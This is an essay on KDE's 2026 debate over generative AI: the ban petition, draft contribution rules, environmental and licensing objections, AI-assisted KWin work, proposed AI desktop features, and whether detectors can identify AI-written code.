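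Judging the result also helps a project short of reviewers keep the contributors who do good work. Under a ban, KDE would have had to turn Liu away or ask him to change how he works, without improving the quality of its code. Graham's draft would have asked him only to keep checking Copilot's suggestions, as he said he already did.

### Whether the draft would have made AI-written code respectable

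According to Goodtech, many contributors objected to the draft because they opposed legitimising closed models in any way. Their concern was the message KDE would send. Comparing the draft's clauses with earlier rules does not address that concern, because KDE could forbid more than before and still signal that using these models is normal.

Petridis stated this view most clearly in his proposal for GNOME. He believes a project's statement on AI should make clear which behaviour the project wants and which it rejects, and should leave developers' workflows alone. The proposal's only operative rule is that nobody may use LLMs to create or modify anything submitted to GNOME. He concedes that GNOME could not enforce this rule and that people would still submit LLM-generated code, but they would at least know it was unwelcome.

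By this standard Graham's draft does badly. It specified how to write commit messages and which tags to leave out, and someone who followed all the rules could feel entitled to have their AI-assisted code considered. Until then, KDE had been vague, and contributors who felt uneasy about using an LLM could suppose that the community disapproved. A participant in the forum thread wanted to strengthen that unease and wrote that using the technology "should be a shameful thing", whereas under the draft only people who used it badly would have had reason to feel ashamed.

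But KDE had already given up most of what these critics wanted to protect. Its developers had discussed their use of Copilot on a public list since 2025, and by July 2026 its wiki had a section on AI tools that told people how to credit their work. A newcomer who read that section was unlikely to conclude that KDE rejected the tools. The draft also showed little enthusiasm for them. It refused to advertise them, turned away autonomous agents and asked the agents' operators for a donation. These provisions also send the kind of signal about norms that Petridis asks for, in this case that KDE grudgingly tolerates the tools.

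Petridis's proposal is also closer to Graham's in practice than their principles suggest. To judge whether a submission falls under his ban, Petridis would ask whether contributors can explain their changes, know the problem they are working on, respect other people's time and speak for themselves instead of through a chatbot. A maintainer applying these tests would close much the same merge requests as one applying Graham's. The outcomes would differ for a developer like Liu, who can explain every line and says openly that an LLM typed it. GNOME would refuse his work under Petridis's rule, while KDE would have accepted it under Graham's.

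So the objection has force for people who think Liu's way of working is itself wrong, but very little for those who mainly want the slop to stop. A forum participant who opposed unenforceable bans wrote that if the aim was an ethical stand, it belonged in a declaration of principles such as KDE's manifesto or code of conduct. KDE could then have recorded its disapproval of the AI companies there and still given maintainers their rule. The two texts would have been a little inconsistent, but no more so than the two halves of Graham's own post.

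## The case for banning generative AI from KDE

KDE for People wanted KDE to refuse AI output even if it was good and the contributor understood every line. Graham's draft would have let maintainers judge the code itself. The petition gave more weight to where the code came from, because it objected to the industry that makes the models.

### What the petition asks for

Wallen quotes the main demands. The ban would cover AI output in code and in assets such as icons. It would also cover the use of AI for merge-request descriptions, issues and translations, including .po files, which hold a program's translated menus and messages. Another demand is that KDE consider its community spaces, to avoid "the introduction of AI topics into Akademy and KDE Planet" and the further normalisation of vibe-coding.

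Reports differ on how much of KDE the ban would cover. Wallen describes a ban on Plasma and its components, while Mills describes one on all KDE projects. Mills is probably right, since Akademy and the blog collection serve the whole community. The scope matters to maintainers of KDE programs outside Plasma, some of whom accept AI-written code. The demands Wallen quotes are about contributions, so it is unclear whether KDE's programs could still offer AI features such as the completion plugins in Kate.

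The demand about community spaces is the hardest to defend. Someone who thinks KDE should refuse AI-written code may still want to hear a talk about it, perhaps to challenge the speaker. Read literally, the demand would also keep critics of AI off Akademy's programme.

Graham recognised almost none of the signatories as KDE contributors, but people had been making most of the petition's arguments on KDE's own mailing lists and forum since 2023.

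### The KDE Eco statement

The petition relies on a statement from KDE Eco, an initiative that began in 2021. Qt's *KDE Eco*, a talk summary, describes the initiative's aim as measuring and reducing the energy that free software consumes. According to the statement, which Wallen quotes, generative AI and LLMs "are not compatible with the values and goals of KDE Eco". Its stated reasons are very high energy and water consumption, rising system requirements that make people discard hardware too early, and "very problematic social and political issues".

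Wallen does not say who wrote the statement, when, or whether anyone in KDE voted on it. The statement refers only to KDE Eco's own values and goals. It therefore shows that people in one part of KDE reject the technology, which supports the petition, but it is not a decision by the whole community.

KDE Eco's community manager, De Veaugh-Geiss, had taken a milder position in 2023, when a developer wanted to build a KDE program for talking to LLMs. In *Interest in building an LLM frontend for KDE*, he compared one possible design to the Tor Browser, whose security levels switch web features on or off. He shared another participant's worry about energy, but suggested that KDE might adopt a rating based on three questions: whether the software is open source, whether people can host the model themselves, and whether the training data is available and free to use. The later statement rules out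 all models, including those that could pass such a test.

### Energy, water and hardware

ECOS, the Environmental Coalition on Standards, sees increasing evidence that AI systems drive up emissions, lock in reliance on fossil fuels and exhaust water, land and raw materials. Graham accepts much of this. In the spring 2026 forum thread, he wrote that he was upset about resource usage and did not expect better technology to solve the problem. He cited Jevons' paradox, the observation that using a resource more efficiently can increase demand so much that total consumption rises.

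Others think the critics exaggerate. Nicola (2026) told fellow developers of free mapping software in *AI/LLM discussion thread* that most arguments against LLMs rest on cherry-picked or misleading information. He reckons that flushing his toilet once uses more water than a year of his LLM use.

Nicola's comparison does not refute ECOS, because one person's chatbot questions can use very little water while an industry with more than a billion users puts a heavy load on rivers and power grids. He was also describing his own habits, and a developer who runs a coding agent all day uses far more computing power than someone who asks a few questions.

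A ban by KDE could save little computing, because it would prevent only what people would otherwise have done for their KDE contributions, and many of them would go on using the same tools at work. The Software Freedom Conservancy, an American charity for free software, similarly says in its June 2026 *Recommendations When Using LLM-backed Generative AI Systems for FOSS Contributions* that individual developers are unlikely to change how the AI companies behave. It still asks developers to think about their usage, for instance by not running to an LLM with every problem, and leaves the environmental assessment to experts.

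KDE Eco's point about hardware applies more to the desktop than to contributions. If Plasma needed a language model to run, people with older computers would have to replace them or do without Plasma. A bug fix written with Copilot does not require more powerful hardware than the same fix typed by hand. The point is therefore a good reason for KDE Eco to oppose the AI-native desktop proposed at Akademy, but it does little to support a ban on AI-written code.

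### Training on other people's work

In the 2023 thread, Ethan B. opposed LLMs because their makers had collected the training data without asking the authors. He would not object to a free and ethical LLM, if one existed. In 2026 a forum user argued that LLMs conflict with the duty in KDE's code of conduct to support others in the community. The user wrote that companies train them by ["DDOSing every FOSS project"]. The companies' crawlers fetch so many pages that they can overwhelm a project's servers.

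Developers outside KDE are just as angry. In *Using AI in OSGeo projects*, Fleischmann (2026) wrote that the AI industry had never respected free-software developers' work, time, values or licences. He found it "a bit ridiculous" that developers should now be the ones to show more respect.

The complaint about consent applies differently to code, because someone who publishes code under a free licence has already allowed strangers, including companies, to study and reuse it on certain conditions. The MIT licence requires people to keep the author's copyright notice, and copyleft licences require anyone who distributes a changed version to use the same terms. A model that reproduces a long passage without the notice breaks the first condition, and a company that puts the passage into a closed product may break the second. Many artists and writers have a simpler complaint, because they never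 gave permission.

Some supporters of a ban would object to generative AI even if every author had agreed to the use of their work. One wrote in the 2026 thread that it erases "the humanity of whatever it touches", and wanted KDE to refuse it in solidarity with writers, artists and journalists. On the forum of Krita, KDE's painting program, moderators no longer allow plugins with AI-generated code. In the discussion of that rule, *Plugins and Tools with integrated AI, AI dependencies or vibed (AI generated)*, a participant wanted to condemn AI-written code as firmly as AI art and not "throw any profession under the bus". KDE's own volunteers include artists, translators and writers, so KDE would partly be supporting its own contributors.

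An opponent replied that KDE has never cared whether a contributor used autocomplete or copied a snippet from another project, provided the result was good and properly licensed. That fairly describes how KDE treats code, but people value a drawing or an essay partly because a person made it, and they seldom value a bug fix for that reason. Even Graham, who opposes a blanket ban, finds all AI-generated art "awful and off-putting". A ban on AI-generated artwork alone would probably have had far more support inside KDE than the whole petition.

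### Dependence on proprietary companies

The best-known coding assistants are proprietary services, so a developer who relies on one cannot inspect it, change it or keep it running if the company raises the price. When the Conservancy announced its recommendations, one critic replied that "a proprietary black box should not be at the heart of FOSS projects".

Graham predicted that the AI bubble would burst, that the models would become five times as expensive to use, and that free offers for free-software projects would be replaced by invitations to talk to the sales department. He still wanted KDE to try AI code review while it was cheap, because developers could learn lasting skills from its good suggestions.

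The danger depends on what KDE would lose if the service disappeared. Without Copilot, Liu would type more slowly, but everyone else could still read and repair his code. But if a maintainer had merged a large component that nobody understood without the model, KDE would have to pay for the model or rewrite the component. The existing rule against committing code one does not understand already covers this.

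A rule requiring contributors to understand their changes doesn't address how AI tools affect developers. The Conservancy warns developers against letting their skills atrophy. One forum user avoided the tools for fear of getting hooked on their "gambling like nature". Over several years, a community could lose people who can work without an assistant, even if each of them understood every change they submitted.

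The Conservancy says it detests using proprietary tools, but it calls them "an appropriate strategic compromise" when they can greatly speed up the improvement of free software. It points out that free-software developers have used proprietary tools to build free replacements for nearly fifty years. For KDE, this argument works only if the tools do speed up the work.

### Copyright and licences

A user worried about plagiarism started the 2026 forum thread. The user cited studies suggesting that LLMs plagiarise in 2 to 5 per cent of cases, or perhaps 10 per cent, but admitted that they might have misread the studies. The lower figure is weak evidence about current coding tools because it comes from a 2023 study of prose written by GPT-2, an early model.

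The licence problem exists whatever the exact rate. A programmer who copies a function from a website can look up its licence, but usually can't if the same function came from an LLM. A participant on KDE's list complained in 2025 that this is because the models give no references for their answers. Another critic of the Conservancy compared AI-written code to clip art with a dubious licence, which a free-software project would reject without much debate.

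The comparison holds only if LLM output is legally dubious in the same way, and nobody knows yet whether it is. The Conservancy warns against assuming that LLMs strip the copyright from code. It expects the courts to take years to decide how licences apply to training. In the meantime it recommends copyleft licences as the safest choice, because every widely used model has a great deal of copyleft code in its training data. It also reminds developers that a patch they ask a tool to write for a copyleft program must carry that program's licence.

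This advice suits KDE's copyleft programs better than a library like syntax-highlighting, for which Cullmann had received an AI-assisted merge request under the MIT licence. The Conservancy says people who release code under non-copyleft licences have more to worry about when they use these tools. But if a model reproduces a passage from a program whose licence is incompatible with KDE's, KDE has a problem whether or not its own code is copyleft.

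Other organisations have accepted the uncertainty. The Linux Foundation's *Guidance Regarding Use of Generative AI Tools for Open Source Software Development* allows AI-generated code in its projects and tells contributors to check the terms of the tool. KDE's March guidelines also leave the licence to the contributor, which led one forum user to ask whether the policy was "faith-based". Another user thought KDE should allow no AI-written code, and that anyone who submitted some anyway would be at fault if it infringed. The user cited no lawyer for this, though a clear prohibition would at least show that KDE had tried to keep such code out.

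A supporter of the ban called it the pragmatic choice because KDE could easily reverse it. This is a good argument for caution, since a project can lift a ban in an afternoon, whereas removing code that other code depends on may take months. But lifting the ban would not so easily bring back people who had left because of it, or make up for the work they had not done. Bizyaev, whose team used AI on the Russian website, warned that such tedious work would take roughly ten times as long under a ban, and that he was unlikely to spend that time on it.

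### Trust among contributors

According to Wallen, KDE for People also holds that AI erodes trust, makes code review harder and harms privacy. The privacy claim matters mainly for bug reports, which can contain personal data, and for AI features on the desktop. It matters little for patches, because KDE's code is already public.

Trust is a more serious matter. Reviewers cannot check where every line comes from, so they rely on contributors to be honest about it. A reviewer who suspects that a chatbot wrote both a newcomer's code and their answers also has less reason to teach that newcomer. Fleischmann thinks LLMs are destroying the ways free-software projects have built their communities, and he is tired of pretending that LLMs make it easier for new people to take part.

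Disclosure might repair some of this without a ban. FreeCAD's *AI policy update* (2026) says the free design program's developers expect contributors to disclose AI use in the pull request, take responsibility for the code and talk to reviewers without chatbots. The Conservancy calls full disclosure "a moral imperative" and wants the commit log to include the tool, its version and a short description of what it did, in machine-readable form. KDE's refusal to credit AI tools in commits contradicts that advice.

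### Whether an industry's harm is a reason to refuse its output

Even if the critics are right about the companies, it doesn't follow that KDE should turn down a good patch because its author used one of their models. QGIS developer Even Rouault expected his project to treat such objections as "political", a kind of topic it tries to avoid because people find it divisive. KDE can't easily say the same about energy while it runs an initiative to reduce software's energy use. But it can care about a harm without refusing everything connected with it.

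One possible reason for refusing is to reduce the harm. KDE is too small for its refusal to have much effect on the AI companies. Many projects refusing together might have more, which is why supporters speak of solidarity, but this is a reason for KDE to refuse only if it expects other projects to join.

Another argument is that people should not profit from a wrong, even one they cannot prevent. A project that refuses stolen code does so even if the owner would never notice. People who regard training as theft put AI-written code in the same category. This argument does not depend on KDE's size, but it depends on the claim that training is theft and applies only to models trained that way.

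Opponents of a ban replied in the forum thread that the models already exist, so refusing them cannot undo the harm of making them. The answer was that companies are still developing and retraining models. This is a good argument against using paid services, whose customers help fund the next model, but a weaker one against downloading an existing model once without paying anyone.

The second reply was that contributors could use such local models, which run on their own computers. One opponent of the ban argued that a volunteer who used a small one to improve documentation bore no meaningful responsibility for Microsoft's data centres. Critics answered that most people would use the big paid services anyway, and that training local models also takes a lot of energy and perhaps involves the same aggressive crawlers. Running a model locally solves the problem of dependence but not that of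 consent, because a company can train a small model on the same scraped data as a large one.

A rule could take account of these differences. In 2025 Petsovits proposed that KDE's developers first try to ban the particular things they hate about AI. If they hate training without consent, they could allow models whose makers had permission. FreeCAD's developers plan to watch for ethically made LLMs. De Veaugh-Geiss's three questions could have served as a starting point for KDE. The result might be close to a ban for now. The Conservancy has described an LLM that would fully respect software freedom, and it admits that no existing system meets the description.

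Paul Brown defends AI more broadly in Linux Magazine's *Leveraging AI Features in KDE Apps*. He blames greedy companies and considers AI itself fine, because it has existed since the 1950s and has helped people digitise old documents and design bridges. But the petition is against generative AI, and its supporters do not mean programs that read old parchment.

In his reply, Graham agreed with most of the complaints, then asked his readers whether they flew, ate meat, drove petrol cars or bought cheap furniture. He argued that everyone makes moral compromises, so people in KDE should not excommunicate each other over this one. A forum user answered that people have to pick their battles, and that not using these tools was "a very easy battle to win", even for someone culpable in other ways. That is a good answer to the charge of hypocrisy, because people who eat meat can still have sound reasons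 not to use an LLM.

It is a weaker argument for a ban, though, because what is easy for one volunteer may be hard for another. An opponent of a ban in the thread gave the examples of contributors who write English as a foreign language, neurodivergent people finding their way around unfamiliar code, and hobbyists with little time. The user who had taken this stand seems to have recognized the difference, and thought it best to let each project's maintainers decide, despite preferring another policy.

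The Software Freedom Conservancy's *Facing LLM-gen-AI in FOSS* (2026) draws a similar line between refusing the tools and making others refuse them. It first recommends that the community "support, not just tolerate" people who reject LLMs, and it also supports project leaders who ban the tools. But the Conservancy wants even those projects to welcome people who submit AI-assisted work and to explain gently why they can't accept it. It says that by November 2025 its staff and volunteer experts no longer thought bans on their own were a good strategy. Both camps in KDE could quote the document, but it supports letting each project choose more than it supports a ban on all of them.

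### Projects that already have bans

According to Wallen, the petition names three precedents: the programming language Zig, the Linux distribution elementary OS, and OBS Studio, a program for recording and streaming video. He does not describe how far their bans go or what happened afterward, so his account shows that established projects are willing to adopt bans, but not whether the bans worked.

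A more precise example in the KDE forum thread is QEMU, a program that imitates one computer on another. Its maintainers decline contributions that they believe "include or derive from AI generated content". Loupe, the GNOME image viewer that Lahtinen had cited, also has a ban. In the discussion *Loupe no longer allows generative AI contributions*, one participant agreed about the problems with LLMs but feared that a complete ban would make projects less accessible to newcomers.

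All of these are single projects, or at least much more unified than KDE, and their maintainers could agree on a rule for the code they maintained. KDE for People asked for one rule across dozens of programs whose maintainers had already made different choices.

The closest precedent is KDE's own instructions for Google Summer of Code, in which newcomers spend a summer working on free software under a mentor. KDE's *GSoC*, a page on the community wiki, tells them under the heading of KDE's "stance" not to use AI for their proposal, code, merge-request descriptions or commit messages. It justifies the rule on code by saying that "KDE cares about licensing, ethics and environment", which are three of the petition's main concerns. It also tells applicants with poor English to write in their own words, because they will never learn otherwise.

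Part of that reasoning applies only to learners. A mentor spends a summer training someone, and gets little in return if a model does the exercises. But the concerns about licensing, ethics and the environment are the same when an experienced developer uses the model. If KDE means what it tells its students, it owes them an explanation of why regular contributors may use these tools when students may not. The same page requires every participant to have a Google account, so KDE was already accepting help from one of the largest AI companies while teaching newcomers to refuse AI-written code.

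## The case for AI in KDE's development and desktop

Whether AI may help write KDE's software is separate from whether the software should contain AI, and KDE could sensibly allow one without the other. For example, a student following KDE's Summer of Code rules could write every line by hand and still be working on an AI feature, such as face recognition in digiKam, KDE's photo manager. In September 2026 people argued about both questions at once because a talk about an AI-built desktop and draft rules on AI-written code appeared within days of each other.

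KDE's developers had mixed up the use of AI in contributions with AI features for users before. In May 2025, their thread about slop drifted from bug reports to Felix Ernst's idea of calling Plasma "free of AI", a slogan that could cover both how Plasma was developed and what features it had. Martin Steigerwald pointed out that features like digiKam's were for users, whereas the thread had begun with contributions. He suggested settling on rules for contributions soon and taking longer to decide what KDE should offer its users.

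The usual objections also apply differently to patches and desktop features. An unclear licence is a serious problem for a patch but has little bearing on whether a search box should use AI to rank its results. Privacy matters far more for a desktop assistant, which may read the user's files, than for a patch. Energy use matters for both, though a developer generates a patch once and a feature runs on every computer where someone has switched it on.

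### Answering for the result

Most developers who defend LLM use argue that the tool doesn't matter if the contributor takes responsibility for the result. Lahtinen took this position in his November 2025 draft, which attributed changes to the contributor "no matter whatever tools they have used".

Jin Liu, who let Copilot type most of his code, saw no difference between it and older autocompletion or a Chinese input method, which guesses the characters a person wants. He later added that these input methods had used language models for three decades, and that large language models differed only in accuracy. He wrote that every Chinese sentence he typed was "by AI" under the broad definition some people in the thread were using.

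His example shows how hard it would be to word a ban on "AI". It is less convincing on copyright, because Copilot can suggest a whole function, possibly from someone else's program, while an input method suggests a few words. Petsovits's answer to the copyright problem was the Linux kernel's rule that contributors must sign off on their code, vouching that the project may distribute it under its licence. He thought such a rule would keep out vibe-coded work but allow AI help too trivial for copyright to matter. It would probably allow most of Liu's completions.

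Wang Gary, a regular contributor, had tried AI tools outside KDE. AI review caught mistakes in his handwritten code, especially in Qt proxy models, which sort or filter data for display and are easy to get wrong. Through coding assistants he found useful functions he hadn't known existed. Chatbots sometimes gave him wrong information about unfamiliar subjects, but he learned from them where to look next. Much of this help would not have put AI-written code into KDE. He rarely let an LLM generate much code for a real project because of the licensing question, and he avoided the tools in KDE until the community agreed on them.

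Graham wanted KDE to try similar uses. Besides code review, he suggested in the spring 2026 forum thread that AI could take over clerical work on bug reports, such as correcting version numbers and asking for missing crash details. This would cover only part of the work on bug reports. In a later appeal for volunteers, he said most of the roughly 160 unconfirmed reports about Plasma's shell were hard to reproduce, often because they needed particular hardware or software.

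Graham's main reason was competition. He thought one highly skilled engineer supervising the AI coding tools Claude or Codex could probably produce a better version of most KDE programs in a few months. His worst nightmare was that unmaintainable vibe-coded software would beat KDE. Another participant replied that such a rival would lack KDE's community, which reports bugs and fixes security holes. The community would matter to people who have relied on Plasma for years, but perhaps not to someone choosing a desktop for the first time. If Graham is right about the speed of these tools, AI review and tidier bug reports won't be enough for KDE to keep up. His argument supports letting experts write code with LLMs, which his September draft would have allowed.

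In *Policy on LLM code?*, Krita's maintainer rejects the idea that anyone can answer for generated code, and calls it a fallacy that such code is fine if the contributor understands it. The maintainer argues that no programmer fully understands the code they work with, or there would be no bugs, and that people who generate code "haven't even put any thought into it". The first point weakens the case against LLMs, because it means projects already accept code that its authors only partly understand. The charge of thoughtlessness fits a vibe coder but not Liu. It is harder to say whether it fits code for KWin that an expert had Claude write almost entirely.

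### Claude's code for KWin

KWin is the part of Plasma that manages windows and combines them into the picture on the screen. Harry Wentland, who works on graphics for AMD's hardware, described his changes to it in *Plane Color Pipeline, CSC, 3D LUT, and KWin* (30 March 2026). He wanted KWin to save power by passing more of the work of showing video to the display hardware. KWin could not pass on video in its raw format, because Linux's new interface for handling colour had no step to convert it.

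Wentland added that step to the kernel, wrote tests and made KWin use it. The video then played on the display hardware, but with visible bands of colour. Before finding the cause, he tried another method. He ran KWin's whole colour calculation in advance for a grid of 17 × 17 × 17 colours and gave the hardware the resulting table, which it could use to estimate the colours in between. This removed the bands and also worked for high-dynamic-range video.

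Wentland said Claude Sonnet, an Anthropic model, "basically wrote all the code". He advised others who work this way to steer the model, review what it produces and not "throw trash at maintainers". He published his KWin code in branches, separate versions that others could inspect and try, and said he would work with maintainers to get it accepted. He expected the KWin part to need more work. The colour table sometimes failed to apply, and he did not know whether his KWin code or AMD's driver was at fault. He also still had to measure the power savings.

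There is no public sign that KDE has merged these changes. In the forum thread *Will Kwin include Claude LLM generated code?*, a user who opposed the changes had seen a news video that described the code as already part of KWin. The user had also read that KDE refused LLM-written code for ethical reasons, although KDE had no such rule for all its projects.

Wentland seems to have done what supporters of the tools ask for, since he tested the code, named its faults and put his reputation behind it. But Graham's draft required full understanding of the code, and Wentland could not yet explain the bands or the failing table. A maintainer could have sent the code back for that reason, just as they could a handwritten patch with the same faults. Petsovits's rule would have been harder for him to meet, because Claude had written far more than a trivial amount and Wentland might not have been able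 to vouch for the copyright however well he understood the code.

If KWin refused AI-written code, such code would still reach KDE users' computers, and KWin's developers would still have to deal with its effects. NVIDIA has built a preview of its Linux driver that supports the same colour interface. In *DRM Per-Plane Color Pipeline API Support for NVIDIA Open GPU Kernel Modules*, Alex Goins of NVIDIA's driver team wrote that Claude had produced nearly all of the code under close human direction and review. The driver exposed a known fault in KWin, and NVIDIA recommended a fix to KDE.

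### A newcomer who used Codex

Another change to KWin makes a better case for AI help, although it contained no AI-written code. *Per-screen virtual desktops* (Kjernsmo, 2005) asked KDE to let each monitor switch between virtual desktops, or sets of windows, independently of the others. KDE marked 18 more reports as duplicates. It's FOSS's *A PHP Dev Just Solved a 20+ Year-Old KDE Plasma Problem* reports that Hynek Schlindenbuch, who finally built the feature, was a PHP programmer with little experience of C++, the language KWin uses, and no earlier contributions to KDE.

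Schlindenbuch disclosed in his merge request how he had used OpenAI's Codex. It generated a quick prototype, which he used as a guide before rewriting everything from scratch. It also explained unfamiliar parts of the system, helped him understand crashes and found a few minor mistakes in his finished code. The work still took him about 200 hours, largely because he didn't know the code or the technologies. KDE merged it in April 2026, and *This Week in Plasma* announced it for Plasma 6.7 (Graham and Veness, 2026).

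The timing of the feature depended on Wayland as well as Codex, because X11, the display system Wayland succeeded, had no concept of several virtual desktops being active at once. Nobody can know whether Schlindenbuch would have managed without Codex. But he learned enough to write the change himself, which counters the fear that these tools always stop beginners from learning.

KDE can also help newcomers without AI. At Akademy, Krause demonstrated a button that gives users a modified copy of a program within minutes, isolated from the rest of their system (Krause, 2026, *KDE Akademy 2026*). The button would spare newcomers most of the setup, but they would still need someone or something to explain the code.

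### The proposal for an AI-native desktop

According to their abstract, Brucherseifer and Mühlig's talk had three parts, on a desktop that people love, an "AI-native" desktop and a "sovereign" desktop. They were not asking KDE to change how it writes code.

The speakers began the part on love with their 2003 study, in which 60 office workers who had never used Linux tried KDE 3.1. Of these, 87 per cent enjoyed using it and 80 per cent thought they could become professionally competent within a week. The speakers concluded that KDE needed careful configuration and honest names, and that employers should treat a move to Linux as a matter of managing people. They think almost all of this still applies.

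For the AI-native part, they proposed Kadai, a small model of the user that people could carry between devices. It would be encrypted and independent of any vendor. Plasma already has Activities, workspaces that people set up for different kinds of task. With Kadai, Plasma would assemble each Activity automatically to suit the person, the device and the moment. Someone opening a laptop before a meeting might find the calendar, notes and relevant documents already laid out.

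The speakers wanted several changes to Plasma to make this possible. One was "declarative reconciliation", which generally means a program describes the desired result and the system works out what to change. They also asked for "per-widget capabilities", probably a way to define what each desktop widget can do, and for more information about each Activity. By "AI-native" they meant that AI would be part of how the desktop works rather than "a chat box bolted to the side".

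They used "sovereign" to mean that users own their model and tools, and that institutions do not depend on a foreign supplier. KDE would provide the desktop and leave file sharing to Nextcloud and the browser to Firefox. They left open who would run such a partnership and what KDE e.V. would need for it.

Public institutions can have much of that sovereignty without any AI. *An Agency, A Need of Sovereignty, and KDE's Will to Conquer the Enterprise* (Ottens and Graham, 2026), another talk at the same Akademy, presented work that a German public fund had commissioned to prepare KDE's software for large organisations. *This Quarter in KDE Digital Sovereignty* (Graham, Ottens and Veness, 2026) lists some of it. Developers added tests to check that stored credentials survive an upgrade and that the previous version of the system still starts afterwards. They also fixed faults in how KDE's calendar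 software handles exceptions to recurring events. Public institutions would probably want these improvements before a desktop that rearranges itself.

The 2003 study doesn't show a need for AI either, because the office workers liked KDE without it. Graham reported that the idea got a chilly reception in Graz and did not think it would ever represent KDE's direction.

### "Make Plasma smart"

Before Akademy, Matija Šuklje had proposed a more modest plan, "Make Plasma smart", as one of the KDE community's 2026 goals and asked for comments in the forum thread *KDE Goal* (2026). He wanted Plasma to recognise that a contact, a face in a photo and the author of a document were the same person. He wrote that this should not need an LLM, but that the linked information would help people who wanted to run a small one on their own computer.

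One participant replied that those people could find third-party tools if they wanted "slop in their desktop so badly". Another found the plan too vague and warned that "smart" systems tend to behave unpredictably and collect a dangerous amount of data. Šuklje said he was not really a coder and asked others what they imagined.

The final version, which drew heavily on ideas from the participant osezer, was much more specific. Plasma's search box would put work files first in a work Activity. If someone regularly opened a document, a web page and a contact together, Plasma would link the three. Plasma would search each program's own index, so it would not need one large database. Small models on the user's computer could recognise spoken commands or label screenshots, while most other features would use ordinary rules and statistics. Programs that run LLMs locally could connect to the desktop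 through standard interfaces.

In a post from Akademy, Graham names only one of the three goals KDE chose, documentation, so the post doesn't show whether "Make Plasma smart" was one of the other two.

### Privacy, dependence and what users want

Osezer argued that malware would find no central store of habits to steal, because Plasma would connect the data only during a search and not save the result. That can't be true of every feature in the plan, because Plasma has to keep a record of what someone opens to learn what they regularly open together. Šuklje gave a better answer, which was that Plasma already stores much of this history and users should be able to switch off anything more. But Osezer thought some features might be on by default or permanently on.

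Kadai would raise the same problem on a larger scale. Encryption protects the model if someone steals the laptop, but Plasma would have to decrypt it to build the desktop, and malware might read it then. The speakers' abstract also leaves open where the AI would run. If it ran on a company's servers, the company might see a detailed profile of the user.

Steigerwald made the best privacy argument for AI in KDE's software. He would rather have KDE integrate local models, off by default, than see more and more users give their data to large companies. A local chatbot is an improvement for people who will use one anyway, but this is no reason for everyone else to start.

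A local model would also avoid dependence on a company. Kadai's independence from vendors would let people change supplier, but they might still need a supplier. Pixel Magazine raised the concern that a desktop that selects what to show comes close to what many people left Windows and macOS to escape. KDE could address both concerns by keeping the desktop fully usable without AI, as Šuklje promised for his plan.

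Nobody in these discussions had good evidence of what KDE's users want. In the thread about KWin, one person wrote that "well over half of peeps" wanted nothing to do with AI, but gave no source. When KDE announced an AI chat program in June 2025, a user commenting on *This Week in KDE Apps* (2025) reported that an acquaintance immediately talked of switching desktops. KDE's anniversary page jokingly suggests taking 30 tech bros to court to stop them building AI data centres, so KDE's promoters seem to expect readers to share some of this dislike. But people who comment on a forum may differ a lot from office workers like those in the 2003 study.

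Keeping AI features off by default should satisfy people who simply don't want to use them, but not those who object to KDE's volunteers building generative AI at all. Older kinds of machine learning draw fewer objections, and one critic in Šuklje's thread said they remained "just fine". Another participant preferred them to LLMs but still resented any supposedly clever device, and wanted such features switched off by default.

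## Can a rule be enforced when AI-written code looks like any other?

A KDE maintainer can reject AI-written code only if someone recognises it. In spring 2026, a participant in the forum thread *(Sorry to bring up a contentious topic) KDE & AI/LLM policy* argued that nobody can recognise good AI-written code, and that a ban would therefore reward people for lying.

### The argument against a ban

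According to this participant, a skilled user's LLM code is "100% indistinguishable from hand-written code", so KDE can only know an LLM was used if the user says so. A ban would give skilled users a reason to lie, because they could still get their code merged by not disclosing the LLM. Unskilled users can't hide their LLM use, and KDE already rejects most of their merge requests, so the participant thought the March guidelines were enough.

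The author was probably Graham. He had made the same argument in November 2025, and another user addressed the author of a later, longer post against a blanket ban as "Nate". In September Graham proposed stricter rules because of a flood of slop. If he was the author, he had changed his mind about the guidelines since spring, when he saw no problem to solve. His draft was still consistent with the earlier argument, since it allowed code that a reviewer could not tell from an expert's.

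The argument depends on skilled users lying rather than obeying the ban or leaving. Some surely would, but Wang Gary had avoided AI tools in KDE while waiting for the community to agree on them, and would probably have respected a ban. One supporter of a ban replied that projects with such rules had not often seen people lie. That is weak evidence, because those projects would not have noticed the lies that succeeded.

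### What detectors can tell

The claim that nobody can recognise skilled AI-written code is partly technical, and recent research partly supports each side. *From Tokens to Files* (2026) describes a test of a detector on 19,445 files from repositories created before 2022, when few programmers had AI help. The detector wrongly flagged 0.55 to 0.81 per cent of them as AI-written, depending on how the researchers read its output.

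The detector relied on more than layout. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means ranking all machine-written code above all human code, a test that looked only at spaces and line breaks scored 0.60. Stripping out all formatting lowered the detector's own score by only 0.035. AI-written code in general therefore differs from human code, although an expert who rewrites half of it may remove much of the difference.

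A detector with an error rate below one per cent could still lead to false accusations in KDE. Suppose an LLM wrote 50 of 1,000 files and the detector caught all 50. It would also flag up to eight of the 950 files that people wrote, so up to about one accusation in seven would be false. Many merge requests change only a few lines, which gives a detector much less code to analyse than a whole file.

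*Code Detectors Have a Half-Life* (2026) presents evidence that detectors also lose accuracy as new models write in new styles, and that the usual accuracy score can hide this. A detector that gives every file the same label still scores 50 per cent on a test with equal numbers of human and AI files. A general-purpose LLM asked to judge the code adapts better to new models, but its answer can depend on the wording of the question or on superficial features of the code.

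*An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (2026) may show this decline. The researchers ran detectors on repositories from 2021 to 2025 and found that the share of code flagged as probably LLM-generated fell in active projects. Programmers took up AI tools rapidly in those years, so it seems more likely that the detectors missed more LLM-generated code than that people generated less of it. The researchers had no record of who had used an LLM, and treated the results only as a proxy for LLM use.

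A detector's result may therefore give a maintainer reason to ask a question, but it is poor grounds for calling someone a liar. In 2025, Graham had worried about arguments over whether a human wrote the code, because nobody can settle them and they exhaust everyone involved.

### KDE's old rule on real names

Graham raised this in the comments on an issue of *This Week in Plasma*, his and Veness's news series, after a reader asked whether KDE seriously accepted AI-generated code. He compared the question to KDE's former insistence on real names. KDE could spot an obviously fake name such as "Max Mustermann", Germany's John Doe, but had no way to check a plausible one. It eventually realised that it was penalising people who were honest about wanting anonymity, and began to accept patches whatever the name. He argued that rejecting AI-written code when the author admits to it would also penalise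 honesty. A contributor had just submitted the first openly LLM-generated change that had seemed correct to Graham.

The blogger Korcenji answered with a longer post, "KDE Take A Moment", and urged KDE to adopt a policy like that of Servo, a browser engine that refused LLM-generated contributions. Korcenji thought other projects had already dealt with the question, and that leaving it open would add to the tension. Graham thanked Korcenji and promised to abide by whatever KDE decided together. But he did not want a rule that encouraged deception, because KDE would have "gained nothing" whenever the deception worked.

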